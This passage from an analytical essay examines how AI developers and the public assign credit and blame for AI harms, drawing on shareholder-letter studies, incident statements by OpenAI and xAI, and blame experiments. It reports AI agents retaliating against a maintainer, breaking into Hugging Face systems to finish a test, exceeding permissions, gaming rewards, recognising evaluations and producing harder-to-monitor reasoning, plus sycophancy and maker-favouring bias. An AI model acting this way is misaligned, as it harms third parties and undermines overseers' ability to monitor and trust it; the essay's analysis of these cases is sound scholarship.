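They then applied their 20 questions to OpenClaw and found 17 of the conditions. Its software licence disclaims liability, and its default settings make the person running an agent less involved in what it does. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent offered code to the maintainers of a popular software library. When they rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on one of them. For more than a week nobody could identify the person behind the agent, which had its own blog and a human-sounding identity. OpenClaw's default template had encouraged the human-sounding identity with the words "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone". The maintainer who was attacked estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side.

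This is a vivid example of how design can leave an agent as the only visible culprit, but it is one case, and the team chose what it considers the most autonomous publicly documented agent. The interviews also weren't designed to answer the team's question. "However hard people try" here means under existing arrangements. Nguyen and colleagues think that new rules or different incentives could in principle remove most of the conditions. No reform can give a machine the ability to feel punishment or remorse, but that matters only if the aim is to punish the machine.

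### Whether people find gaps or make them

Some gaps would remain even if everyone behaved well, because nobody can imagine every harm beforehand. But Matthias gives an example of a blameless accident that involves no machine learning. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars, where radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm. We call this an accident and share the cost through taxes and insurance. It's hard to see why an unforeseeable accident with a language model would need a different theory.

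Other gaps result from someone's choices. If Larkfield kept no records of what Tern did, or if its contract made the bookkeeper liable for actions she had no practical way to check, then Larkfield helped make it hard to find someone to blame and can hardly use that as an excuse.

If people can make gaps in responsibility, they can also agree to close them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign as it finds useful. The paper draws on maritime law, under which a court can seize and sell a ship when its owner is out of reach, and suggests that a court could similarly seize the funds of an AI agent that has outlived its owner. This might compensate victims of agents that have no owner, but it would be a bad way to handle Tern's case.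 If Tern were the defendant and had $1,000 in its account, the victim would get at most $1,000, and Larkfield would have a new way to avoid paying the rest.

In 2004 Matthias wanted lawmakers to deal with the responsibility gap, and he never meant it to protect manufacturers. The Irish Times (2023) reported his view that closing it means tackling companies like Google and Apple. Those companies have more reason to be able to trace successes than failures. If Larkfield doesn't record which decisions shaped Tern, nobody can trace either the break-in or the persistence to those decisions, but customers will still credit Larkfield for the persistence without asking to see the records.

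## How companies explain their successes and failures

Part of the accusation against developers is the factual claim that they engage in self-serving attribution. For more than forty years, researchers have studied whether other companies do this, mostly by reading letters to shareholders. In these letters, usually printed near the front of the annual report, chief executives comment on the year's results. Few rules govern what the letters contain, and auditors check only that they don't contradict the accounts, so chief executives can explain the results more or less as they like.

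### Letters to shareholders

Researchers look for sentences that explain a result, then classify the result as good or bad and its cause as internal or external to the company. A chief executive who writes "Our new range lifted sales" is explaining a good result by an internal cause, while "The recession cut our profits" explains a bad result by an external one. A set of letters shows self-serving attribution if good results are mostly explained by internal causes and bad results mostly by external ones.

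In 1983 Bettman and Weitz published a study of 181 letters to shareholders from 1972 and 1974. They recorded whether each cause given for a company's results was internal or external, whether it was likely to last, and whether managers could control it. According to *The Construction of Reality* (Hooghiemstra, 2003), they found that managers tended to attribute good results to lasting internal causes they could control, and bad results to temporary external causes they could not. Shareholders who believed these letters would have expected the good results to continue and the bad ones to stop.

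Later studies found much the same. Clapham and Schwenk (1991), in *Self‐serving attributions, managerial cognition, and company performance*, examined five years of letters from 20 electricity and gas companies. Tsang (2002), in *Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, repeated Bettman and Weitz's study with 208 annual reports from Singapore, published in 1985 and 1994.

Hooghiemstra's own study is the most useful for comparing countries. He and his coders read 278 letters and found 1,420 explanations for 911 results. The coders agreed closely, scoring 0.96 on whether a result was good or bad and 0.81 on whether its cause was internal or external, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The table gives the average shares per letter, leaving out explanations that the coders couldn't classify and those of the form "in spite of the recession, sales rose".

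| Country | Letters | Good results with internal causes | Bad results with external causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 104 | 87% | 65% |
| Japan | 104 | 79% | 75% |
| Netherlands | 70 | 75% | 41% |
| All three | 278 | 81% | 62% |

American, Japanese and Dutch managers all took most of the credit for good results, but the Dutch blamed themselves for bad results more often than they blamed outside causes. Walter Aerts also found, in studies of Belgian companies, that managers took credit freely without shifting blame. According to a summary of Hooghiemstra's later work, *Explaining Performance in Annual Reports* (2009), Japanese executives blamed outside causes even more than Americans did, but this difference was not statistically significant in the 2003 study.

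These studies count the explanations managers gave without checking whether they were true. Many of the Japanese letters date from the years around the Asian financial crisis, which began in 1997, and a company that blamed the crisis for a fall in sales may well have been right. But economic conditions should also help explain good years. In the letters Hooghiemstra studied, managers attributed 62% of bad results to external causes, but only 19% of good ones. The economy's real effects on these companies are unlikely to have been that lopsided.

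The pattern is also only a tendency. Even in letters meant to reassure investors, managers attributed 38% of the bad results to internal causes. If AI companies behave the same way, we should expect them to accept blame in many incident statements, so a few such statements would not refute the accusation.

### Two explanations of the pattern

Psychologists disagree about why people explain themselves this way. One view is that managers engage in *impression management*, choosing explanations that will make readers think well of them. The other is that they honestly misperceive the causes. People usually intend to succeed, so when they do, they easily see a connection between their actions and the result. When they fail, nothing they were trying to do explains it, so they look for a cause elsewhere.

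The company's incident statement could reflect an honest mistake or a deliberate omission. Larkfield's engineers spent months making Tern persistent, so when Tern finishes a blocked task, they recognise the result of their work. None of them was working towards a break-in, so when one happens, they look for something unusual about that day and find a password in an old file. They could then write a sincere statement that omits the most important cause, the reward for finishing tasks. Or they could know that the reward encouraged the break-in and leave it out because customers will read the statement.

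Tsang found strong support for honest misperception in the Singapore letters, whereas Bettman and Weitz's data had not clearly favoured either explanation. Clapham and Schwenk also leaned towards misperception. They found that companies with more self-serving letters generally had worse earnings growth. One possible reason is that managers who believe their own excuses don't correct their mistakes.

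There is also evidence for impression management. Staw and colleagues studied 87 companies and found that managers blamed outside causes more when the share price had fallen further. *Self-serving bias in annual report narratives* (2012) compared letters from Europe's most highly valued companies and found more self-serving explanations in crisis years than in non-crisis years. It interprets this as a sign that managers use bad economic conditions to make themselves look good. But both findings also fit honest misperception, and even accurate reporting, since outside causes do more damage in a crisis.

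A better test is to compare what the same managers write in public and in private. Hooghiemstra describes a 1995 study in which Fiol did this and found that internal planning documents referred more to threats, while letters to shareholders referred more to opportunities. This suggests that the managers knew about problems they chose not to stress. However, planning documents have a different purpose, and part of a planner's job is to identify threats.

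Both causes probably contribute. The psychologist Ziva Kunda suggested that wanting to reach a certain conclusion may prompt reasoning that feels objective. This makes it difficult to call a company dishonest without seeing its internal records as well as its public statements. Whether or not the company is dishonest, the victim of an incident gets an incomplete explanation.

### Taking the blame to look in control

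A company that wants to look good may also have a reason to accept blame. In a 1984 study, Salancik and Meindl used 18 years of reports from 18 companies to compare those with stable performance to those with unstable performance. They argued that managers of the unstable companies had little real control over results and used their explanations to create an impression of control.

Managers of the stable companies showed the usual pattern, but managers of the unstable ones claimed responsibility for both good and bad results. They seemed reluctant to blame events they couldn't control, perhaps because admitting a lack of control would worry investors. When they did mention such events, they also announced executive changes, which implied that somebody was dealing with the problem.

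The unstable companies that explained themselves this way did better afterwards. Accepting blame may not be what helped them, because managers may be readier to admit to a problem they already know how to fix. The sample was also small, and Aerts found the opposite in Belgium, where managers of unstable companies were more inclined to blame outside causes.

Hooghiemstra also describes an experiment by Limacher that suggests another reason to be frank. Readers of an optimistic letter thought better of a company that had done well, but worse of one that had done badly. A chief executive who sounds cheerful when everyone already knows the results are bad may lose credibility.

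AI developers resemble the unstable companies in that they can't reliably predict what a model will do, even though they choose the data and rewards. If Salancik and Meindl are right, such a company might say "we got this wrong and have fixed it" because admitting that it doesn't fully control what it sells would be more alarming. A confession is therefore poor evidence of how much control the company had, though it does count against the claim that developers always disown their failures.

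### Looking for the pattern in AI companies

No study seems to have counted credit and blame in AI companies' own texts. The closest is *What is Safety?*, in which De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic distribute responsibility in 75 documents about safety from their websites. They found that the companies present safety as a duty they share with users, governments and others, but leave it unclear who is accountable for harm once it has happened.

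This fits the part of the accusation about blame, although asking others to help prevent harm is different from blaming them for it afterwards. De and colleagues left out marketing material unrelated to safety, so they could not compare how the companies talk about success. They also interpreted the documents instead of counting explanations.

The companies' products may show a different kind of bias. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) describes a test in which 21 models from seven AI companies discussed 206 negative news stories about those companies. Some played down their own makers' controversies. The test doesn't show whether anybody intended this, or how the companies' staff explain failures.

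Anyone repeating the shareholder studies with AI companies would have trouble deciding whether the model is an internal or external cause. Hooghiemstra counted the success of a company's products as an internal cause. By that rule, "our model broke into another company's systems" counts as accepting blame, but critics hear it as an excuse. A useful study would need separate categories for the company's staff, its model and outsiders. It should also record whether the company connects the model's behaviour to anything its staff chose, such as a training reward or the decision to release the model.

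We can look for this pattern in a few launch posts and incident statements from OpenAI and xAI. They can't show how common the pattern is, because they come from only two companies and the failures they discuss drew a lot of attention. They also leave out what the companies argue in court.

### ChatGPT's flattery

OpenAI credited its staff in *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), the post that launched one of ChatGPT's models. "We trained a single new model", it wrote, to handle text, images and sound together. It also advertised safety "built-in by design", through filtered training data and further training. But it admitted that it was only beginning to explore the model's abilities and limits.

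The flattering version of ChatGPT mentioned earlier was an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI began withdrawing within days. OpenAI wrote in its initial explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that "we focused too much on short-term feedback" and "We fell short". It also offered the partial excuses that good qualities such as being supportive can have "unintended side effects" and that no single personality can suit 500 million people.

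OpenAI was much more specific in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which followed on 2 May. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, and the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for it.

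Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway, because its other tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI called this "the wrong call" and wrote that interpreting users' feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility". Willison (2025), a software developer, had found the earlier explanation "relatively thin" but compared this one to "a good outage postmortem", the report engineers write after a service fails.

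OpenAI identified a reward, a missing test and a decision by its own staff, all of which made the company look worse. Critics accuse developers of doing almost the opposite. OpenAI also wrote "We can't predict every issue", which in context is mainly a warning that future tests will miss things too. It would be a poor excuse here, since the company's testers had noticed something wrong.

The comparison between the launch post and the explanations is imperfect, because OpenAI was celebrating the original model in May 2024 and the failure came from an update almost a year later. OpenAI had expected the update's effects to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so the explanations did not contradict any earlier boast about the update.

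### Grok's offensive posts

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which answers people on the social network X. On 4 July 2025 Musk said Grok had been "significantly improved", as KnowTechie reported. Within days the chatbot was posting antisemitic messages and calling itself "MechaHitler".

xAI's early response, which Bloomberg Government quoted in *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), gave no cause. The company wrote on Grok's account that it was removing the posts, that it "is training only truth-seeking", and that X's users were helping it to find problems. Musk added that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts and too easy to manipulate, which made the users part of the explanation.

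A few days later xAI apologised and gave a fuller account. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traced the posts to an update to "an upstream code path", which had brought back some old instructions and made Grok "deviate from its intended behavior". It said the underlying language model was not at fault. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* lists some of the instructions, which included not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct" and replying like a human. xAI said these instructions had led Grok to ignore its "core values" in order to be engaging.

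An update is an internal cause, but xAI's account doesn't say who made it. The shareholder studies found similar language. A company that writes "pre-tax charges reduced the result" gives a technical cause without saying whose decision was behind it. Hooghiemstra's coders could not classify 22% of explanations as internal or external, largely because of this kind of language. Aerts suspected that companies use it to blur responsibility for bad results. His Belgian data only partly supported this, because managers preferred plain language when explaining good results but showed no preference either way when explaining bad ones.

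Somebody at xAI had written Grok's old instructions, presumably to make the chatbot blunt and entertaining. The phrase "intended behavior" obscures this, because xAI must at some point have intended Grok to follow them. Separating the update from the language model also let xAI apologise for Grok's posts without taking back Musk's boast. The distinction may be accurate, but users who had enjoyed talking to Grok had been responding to its instructions as well as its model.

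Still, xAI deserves some credit for publishing the instructions. They show outsiders that people had asked for some of the tone that went wrong, which an apology alone could not have shown.

xAI's surprise is harder to excuse because it had explained an earlier failure in a similar way, so it already knew that a change to Grok's instructions could produce this kind of post. In May 2025, after Grok engaged in Holocaust denial, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised that nobody would be able to change Grok's instructions without a review. In July, lawmakers wrote to xAI to ask what checks it had introduced (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office).

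### The Hugging Face incident

In its statements about the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI mixes blame with claims about what its models can do. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that the incident was "driven by a combination of OpenAI models", which had been "hyperfocused" on solving a test. It also disclosed that, to measure what the models could do, it had made them less likely to refuse and had left some safeguards off. It did not call these choices mistakes.

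News organisations read this statement in opposite ways. An Associated Press report in the Philadelphia Inquirer was headlined *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), though OpenAI's statement doesn't contain the words "going rogue". Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that the company "publicly claimed responsibility" that day. The two readings differ mainly over whether a company that names its own model as the cause is accepting blame or passing it on.

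In the same statement, OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and referred to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* describes public disagreement over whether the statement was a confession or an advertisement. It could be both, because a break-in that alarms the victim may impress a customer who wants an AI system to find security holes. In the shareholder studies, by contrast, a result is either good or bad for the company.

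OpenAI accepted more blame on 26 August, in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and identified several failures of its own:

- It had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all its internal tests.
- It had a system for monitoring models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. It later estimated that its current version would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.
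- Its training had reinforced related kinds of cheating, which may have made the models more likely to behave this way.
- One of its teams had seen warning signs in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious they were.

Journalists put some of this more bluntly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" the signs. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* highlights the finding that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment.

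OpenAI also wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". That could excuse the company of intending the harm, but not of carelessness, and the warning signs in May are possible evidence of carelessness.

OpenAI's choice of verb affected how much it admitted. In its technical report, as quoted by Fortune, the company wrote that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In a blog post the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which admits that the company fell short of a standard and not only that an earlier response was possible. The difference may only reflect that different people drafted the two documents.

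The August account also resembles, in some ways, the letters that Salancik and Meindl studied. OpenAI followed its admissions with a long list of remedies, including stricter isolation of its tests, more monitoring and a pause in some training. It called the incident a "warning shot" for the world as well as for itself, and predicted that other companies' models would soon have similar abilities. The remedies may well reassure readers, and the prediction makes OpenAI's failure look partly like a problem for the whole industry. Neither is a reason to doubt the admissions, some of which were embarrassing.

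OpenAI named more of its own choices in August than in July. Its later post about flattery also named more than the earlier one, and xAI's apology was fuller than its early response. Honest investigation could explain this pattern, since companies know little in the first few days, but so could outside pressure. In the Hugging Face case, two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, were publishing their own report, which would have made omissions risky. Anyone who judges a developer by its first statement will probably underestimate how much blame it eventually accepts.

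### Credit for GPT-6 Astra

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post from later in 2026, describes most of the achievements, including two new results about prime numbers, as things the model did. However, it credits OpenAI's "years of research and big bets" for the model as a whole.

One result concerns how close together primes can be, however far along the number line we go. For more than a decade, mathematicians could prove only that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. OpenAI credited the mathematician Julia Stadlmann with recently reducing this to 240, and wrote that Astra "helped establish" a bound of 186. The other concerns unusually large gaps between primes, where Astra improved part of a formula that had not changed for more than 80 years. OpenAI named Stadlmann for the earlier record but none of its own staff for the new ones. Its use of "helped" implies that somebody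 else contributed, but it didn't say who.

Crediting Astra with a proof looks modest, but it's also good marketing. Customers can pay to use Astra but can't hire OpenAI's mathematicians, so a proof by Astra is a better advertisement than a proof by the mathematicians. A company may therefore have a reason to write "the model did it" about a success as well as a failure. Critics who look only at whether a sentence begins with "we" or "the model" will miss this motive.

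OpenAI was less modest about safety. It built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. Without the safeguards of a public product, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exceeded its permissions 48% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI presented Astra's good behaviour as the latest product of its "long-running research program".

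As in Larkfield's case, taking credit for this improvement implies some control over whether models stay within bounds, though it doesn't show that OpenAI knew before July how to prevent the break-in.

OpenAI also disclosed in the launch post that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. It attributed this to "Astra's greater control over written reasoning" on simpler tasks and the model's ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. OpenAI thus credited its own research for Astra's good behaviour but attributed a new danger to Astra's abilities, without mentioning any training choices that might have led to them. Of all these documents, the launch post comes closest to the pattern critics describe.

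The explanation may be correct, if incomplete. OpenAI volunteered the bad news on launch day and wrote that it took the decline seriously. Transformer quotes Tomek Korbak, one of OpenAI's safety researchers, as "deeply worried" about the trend, because the company's safety strategy has no good substitute for monitoring a model's reasoning.

Transformer also reports that Astra often recognises when someone is testing it, and that Apollo Research found its own tests of the model less informative as a result. If Astra stayed within bounds partly because it recognised the tests, the perfect score OpenAI claimed credit for overstates how well its training worked.

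## How wording and apparent autonomy move blame

Critics assume that people blame a company less if, like Larkfield, it makes "the model" the subject of its incident statement. Psychologists have tested this by giving people different descriptions of a harm and asking who is responsible.

Such wording might make people blame the AI more and the company less. The first effect doesn't guarantee the second, because there is no fixed amount of blame to divide. A reader could decide that Tern behaved outrageously and also that Larkfield was reckless to release it. Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* begins with a real case from 2020, when Stanford Medical Center gave early COVID-19 vaccine doses to only seven of its 1,300 or so resident physicians. Its leaders attributed this to "very complex algorithms", and some protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks", but the leaders still had to apologise.

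The way researchers measure blame can also create a trade-off that participants don't have in mind. Some studies ask them to divide 100% of the responsibility between the AI, the company and others, so any extra blame for the AI reduces someone else's share. Other studies ask them to rate each one separately, which allows all the ratings to rise together.

### Grammar and human likeness

Grammar can affect how much people blame someone. In an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky, participants read about a woman whose tablecloth caught fire. They blamed her more, and held her liable for more money, if the text read "she toppled the candle" than if it read "the candle toppled". Other researchers have since replicated this result.

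*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes a similar experiment with an invented chatbot, Dr. AI, which recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people end up in hospital and one dies. In the "agent" version, Dr. AI "made an error" when it recommended the cure. In the "instrument" version, the company is the subject of the opening sentence, and the cure "was generated by" Dr. AI. The researchers recruited 157 students and kept the 122 who finished and could recall the story. The students rated the company, the AI and the patients separately, from 1 to 100.

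Petersen and Almor conclude that the agent version lowered the company's responsibility, but the company's average rating was slightly higher in the agent version (72) than in the instrument version (69). The AI's average was about 50 in both. Their conclusion comes from a statistical model that also accounts for how much experience each student had with AI. Using a model is reasonable because many students chose 0, 50 or 100, which can make the averages misleading. Still, an effect that appears only in the model needs more support than one that also appears in the averages.

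The models' results are hard to interpret too. Petersen and Almor fitted one model to ratings of the AI's responsibility and another to ratings of the company's. The effect of wording had the same sign in both models, and so did the way that effect changed with experience. But they concluded from the first model that agent wording raised the AI's responsibility among students with little experience, and from the second that it lowered the company's. Unless they coded the wording differently in the two models, one of these conclusions is probably wrong. The two versions also differ in more than grammar, since only the agent version calls the recommendation an error.

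Joo changed how human the AI seemed in three studies from early 2022. In the first, 180 people each read three scenarios drawn from real incidents, such as a photo app that labelled Black people as gorillas. They divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point on a seven-point scale of how much mind they saw in the AI, participants gave it about 4 percentage points more responsibility and the company about 3 percentage points less.

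In the second study, 163 people read about an AI with or without a human identity. One version described it as a tall 30-year-old man who had a dog and liked *Star Wars*. This time, people rated each party's blame separately. They blamed the humanlike AI more, but they did not blame the company less. If anything, blame for the other parties rose slightly, though the increase was not statistically significant.

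In the third study, Joo went back to having participants divide up 100% of the blame, and the company's share fell again. The study had only 101 participants, and the AI's rise and the company's fall were both barely significant, even on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. The more usual two-tailed test would roughly double the p-values, from just under 0.05 to between 0.08 and 0.09, and neither result would pass the conventional cut-off. So Joo found less blame for the company only where the method forced a trade-off, and warns that the results are sensitive to how people record their blame. Even the humanlike AI received less blame than the company.

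The same doubt applies to a correlation reported in *The effects of AI anthropomorphism on trust and responsibility*. Mello and colleagues gave 430 people six descriptions of things an AI home assistant had done, some good and some bad. The assistant was described as very, slightly or not at all humanlike. People blamed it more when the description was more humanlike. Participants who gave the AI more responsibility tended to give its company less, with a correlation of −0.68, which the researchers call strong evidence that responsibility moves from one to the other.

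Mello and colleagues describe their measure as "ratings of responsibility to multiple actors", which could mean either method. If participants had to divide a fixed total, much of the correlation might be arithmetic. Suppose they divided 100% between the AI, the company and a user, and that the AI's and the company's shares varied equally from person to person. The correlation between those two shares would then have to be

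r = v²/2 − 1

where v is how much the user's share varied compared with each of the others. If all three varied equally, v is 1 and r is −0.5. If the user always got the same share, v is 0 and r is −1. A correlation of −0.68 requires only that the user's share varied 80% as much as the others.

If participants rated each party separately, a strongly negative correlation is much stronger evidence that people see the AI and the company as alternative targets of blame, because harsh judges tend to give everybody high ratings, which would push the correlation upwards. But it would not show that the description had lowered the company's blame, since some people may think of an AI as a product and others as an agent, whatever they read. The experiment's direct result is that humanlike descriptions increased the AI's blame.

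Participants also rated good actions. If the trade-off holds for those too, a company that presents its AI as an independent agent may get less credit as well as less blame.

The largest of these experiments found little effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed responses from 815 Americans who answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages about it. Some read about language models and others about recommendation systems, in either humanlike or neutral language. For example, people given the humanlike version read that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while those given the neutral version read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

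Hou and colleagues described small and large harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI from most to least responsible, with no ties. Humanlike language made no substantial difference to these rankings or to views on other subjects, such as whether people will lose control of AI. The researchers used a statistical method that can support the absence of an effect, which is better evidence than failing to find one. They also gave 97 people articles about catastrophic risks from AI, which did change their views, so a single reading session could change at least some opinions.

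However, a ranking could miss a real shift, because someone who lowered the company's share of the blame from 80% to 55% would still rank it first. And the humanlike language was in general articles about the technology, whereas Larkfield's is in its description of the harm. The result is evidence against the idea that phrases like "the model thinks" quickly change whom people hold responsible for AI's harms in general, but we can't infer from it how a reader would interpret one company's incident statement.

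Companies may also have reason to describe their products as humanlike because doing so might make people trust them. The evidence for this is also mixed. In a study by Mello and colleagues, 309 people talked to a chatbot and trusted it more when it used humanlike language. But Inie and Druga (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, gave 954 people descriptions of invented products and found no overall preference for trusting those described as humanlike. Talking to a chatbot that sounds humanlike may affect people more than reading a humanlike description of a product.

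### Who gets the credit

Most of these experiments are about harm, but developers are also accused of taking credit for success. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, compared responsibility for good and bad outcomes. They gave 746 people a story about a driver whose car had an AI assistant that could warn of danger by speaking or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was either active or inactive, and the car either crashed or didn't. Participants rated the responsibility of the driver and the assistant on a scale from −100 to 100.

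When the assistant was active, people held it an average of 86 points more responsible when the car avoided a crash than when it crashed. The driver's rating hardly depended on the outcome. After a crash, people held the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant, but when the car avoided one, the two got roughly equal credit.

This may be reasonable, even though it looks like a bias in favour of AI. An assistant that gives a good warning has done its job even if the driver then crashes, so we would expect it to get credit when the warning works and little blame when it doesn't. The story would be closer to Tern's if the assistant itself had steered the car into a wall.

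People also blamed the driver less for a crash when the assistant was active, by 28 points on average. In a second experiment, 194 people read about a similar warning device that did not use AI, and they did not significantly divide responsibility between device and driver. Longin and colleagues found this difference surprising because the first group had mostly agreed that the AI was just a tool. People can apparently hold something partly responsible without thinking of it as a person. But the participants had no company to blame, so we can't tell whether they gave the assistant credit and blame that they would otherwise have given its maker.

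Users seem to fare worse. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested the thesis that people who use generative AI get less credit for good results but no less blame for bad ones. They asked 1,802 people in four countries about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. The post either helps many people or harms them with disinformation. Robin wrote it without AI, used a standard language model, or used one trained on Robin's earlier writing. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100. The table gives the differences between these groups in points, with italics for those that are not statistically significant.

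| Country | Credit: standard model compared with no AI | Credit: personalised model compared with standard | Blame: standard model compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −19 | +14 | +11 |
| United States | −25 | +18 | *+5* |
| China | −12 | *+5* | *−3* |
| Singapore | no data | +18 | no data |

In all three countries with usable data, participants gave Robin less credit when Robin used a standard model than when Robin used no AI, but they did not give less blame, and British participants gave more. (A programming error spoiled the no-AI groups in Singapore.) This supports the thesis about users. Participants also gave Robin more blame than credit overall, but Earp and colleagues caution against comparing those ratings directly, since a point of credit may not equal a point of blame. They also excluded more than a quarter of the British and American participants, mostly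 for failing a comprehension check.

If people judge Tern's users the same way, the bookkeeper who clears her backlog with Tern gets less credit for the work but is still blamed if she was careless. We can't tell who, if anyone, gets the credit she loses, because participants rated only Robin. Some people may think the model or its developer deserves it, while others may think a post written with so little effort deserves less credit altogether.

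### When nobody can blame the AI

An AI can't pay damages, so a court has to find fault with people or companies. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *No One to Blame*, studied how people reassign the AI's share of the blame when they have to. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors, taught them a simplified legal test of fault, and gave each two of four stories in which somebody suffers a $100,000 loss.

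One story closely resembles Tern's. A restaurant owner gives an AI the password to a server he shares with an electronics shop, and asks it to fix his slow website. He doesn't mention that the shop's data is on the server too. The AI finds that the server is full and, without asking, deletes old orders, most of which belong to the shop. The shop's owner had ignored two emails advising him to back up his files.

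The jurors first divided the fault, in percentages, between the victim, the user, the AI and the company that developed and deployed it. Next, the researchers explained that the AI is not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again without it. Finally, the jurors learned legal rules for turning fault into money and divided the fault a third time.

In the first round, 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one of their two stories. Jurors blamed the AI in about 37% of the answers about the deleted data, compared with about 10% of those about a diet plan, where the AI's advice had been safe and the victim's friend had added a dangerous fast. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deletion and its company none, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Critics fear this reaction. But another juror who blamed the AI said that "it can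 only do that if the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

Jurors who saw more humanlike qualities in the AI systems they use were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the story. The correlations were about 0.1, too small to distinguish from zero. This doesn't contradict Joo's findings, because Nguyen and colleagues asked about the jurors' own AI systems, not that one. The correlations do suggest that people can blame an AI without seeing it as very humanlike.

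Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the second round with a story about a leaked manuscript. An author emails his unpublished novel to a friend, who uploads it to an AI to get feedback. The company trains its AI on users' uploads unless they opt out, and the AI later reproduces parts of the novel for strangers. The author loses his book deal. Three jurors gave the same first answer but different second answers:

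| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Second answer, juror A | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second answer, juror B | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second answer, juror C | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Juror A gave all of the AI's 15 points to the company. Juror B kept everyone else's fault in the same proportions, dividing each share by 0.85 to bring the total back to 100. Juror C gave 15 more points to the victim and 10 more to the user. Of those 25 points, 15 came from the AI and 10 from the company, whose share fell from 40 to 30.

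Under a rule where each defendant pays only for its own share, the company would owe the author $55,000 by juror A's answer, about $47,000 by juror B's and $30,000 by juror C's. If the friend had no money, the author would recover less than a third of his loss under juror C's answer.

Nguyen and colleagues call the movement of fault from the AI to the victim or user "blame leakage", and they measure it in two ways. For the absolute measure, they assume that the company should take all of the AI's fault, as juror A thought, and count any increase in the victim's or user's share as leakage. By this measure, blame leaked in 73% of the answers that had given the AI some fault (71 of 97). It went to the user alone in 31 of the 71, the victim alone in 23, and both in 17.

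The proportional measure counts leakage only if the victim or user ends up with more fault than juror B's method would give them. This happened in 26 of 95 answers (27%), excluding two answers that had given the AI all the fault. Juror C's answer counts as leakage on both measures. It gives the victim about 13 points more than juror B's method would, and the user about 4 points more.

The right measure depends on whether the company should be held responsible for its AI. If the AI is a product, or something like an employee, the company should take on the AI's share of the fault, and 73% is the relevant figure. But many of those jurors spread the AI's fault among everyone who remained without thinking worse of the victim or user, which is natural if nobody has told them who is responsible for the AI. The lower figure is better evidence that removing the AI changed how jurors compared the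 people involved.

Even 27% may be too high, because the measure leaves little room for rounding. For jurors who first gave the AI 15 points, a change of more than 1.5 points could count as leakage. Someone who agreed with juror B but preferred round numbers might answer 10, 45 and 45, which would count as leakage because it gives the user almost 4 points more than exact proportions would. Rounding could equally favour the company, as in 10, 50 and 40, but the measure doesn't subtract such answers from the 27%. There was also no comparison group that simply answered the question twice, and some people change their minds whenever they are asked to reconsider.

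Some legal rules set thresholds at which a small change in fault has a large effect on money. For example, a victim with 50% of the fault may get nothing, while one with 49% gets about half the loss. In the third round, Nguyen and colleagues expected jurors to adjust their answers to help the victim, but only about 4% of answers crossed a threshold after jurors learned about it, compared with about 2% in the group that learned rules without thresholds. None of the jurors who crossed a threshold and explained why mentioned the money. One cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same reasons as before.

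Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a careless company and a careless user should each be liable for the full amount the victim is entitled to recover. Under Juror C's division of blame, the author could then collect $75,000 from the company even if his friend had no money. This rule would not help when jurors shift blame to the victim, because the victim's own fault still reduces the award.

### Evidence that people still blame humans

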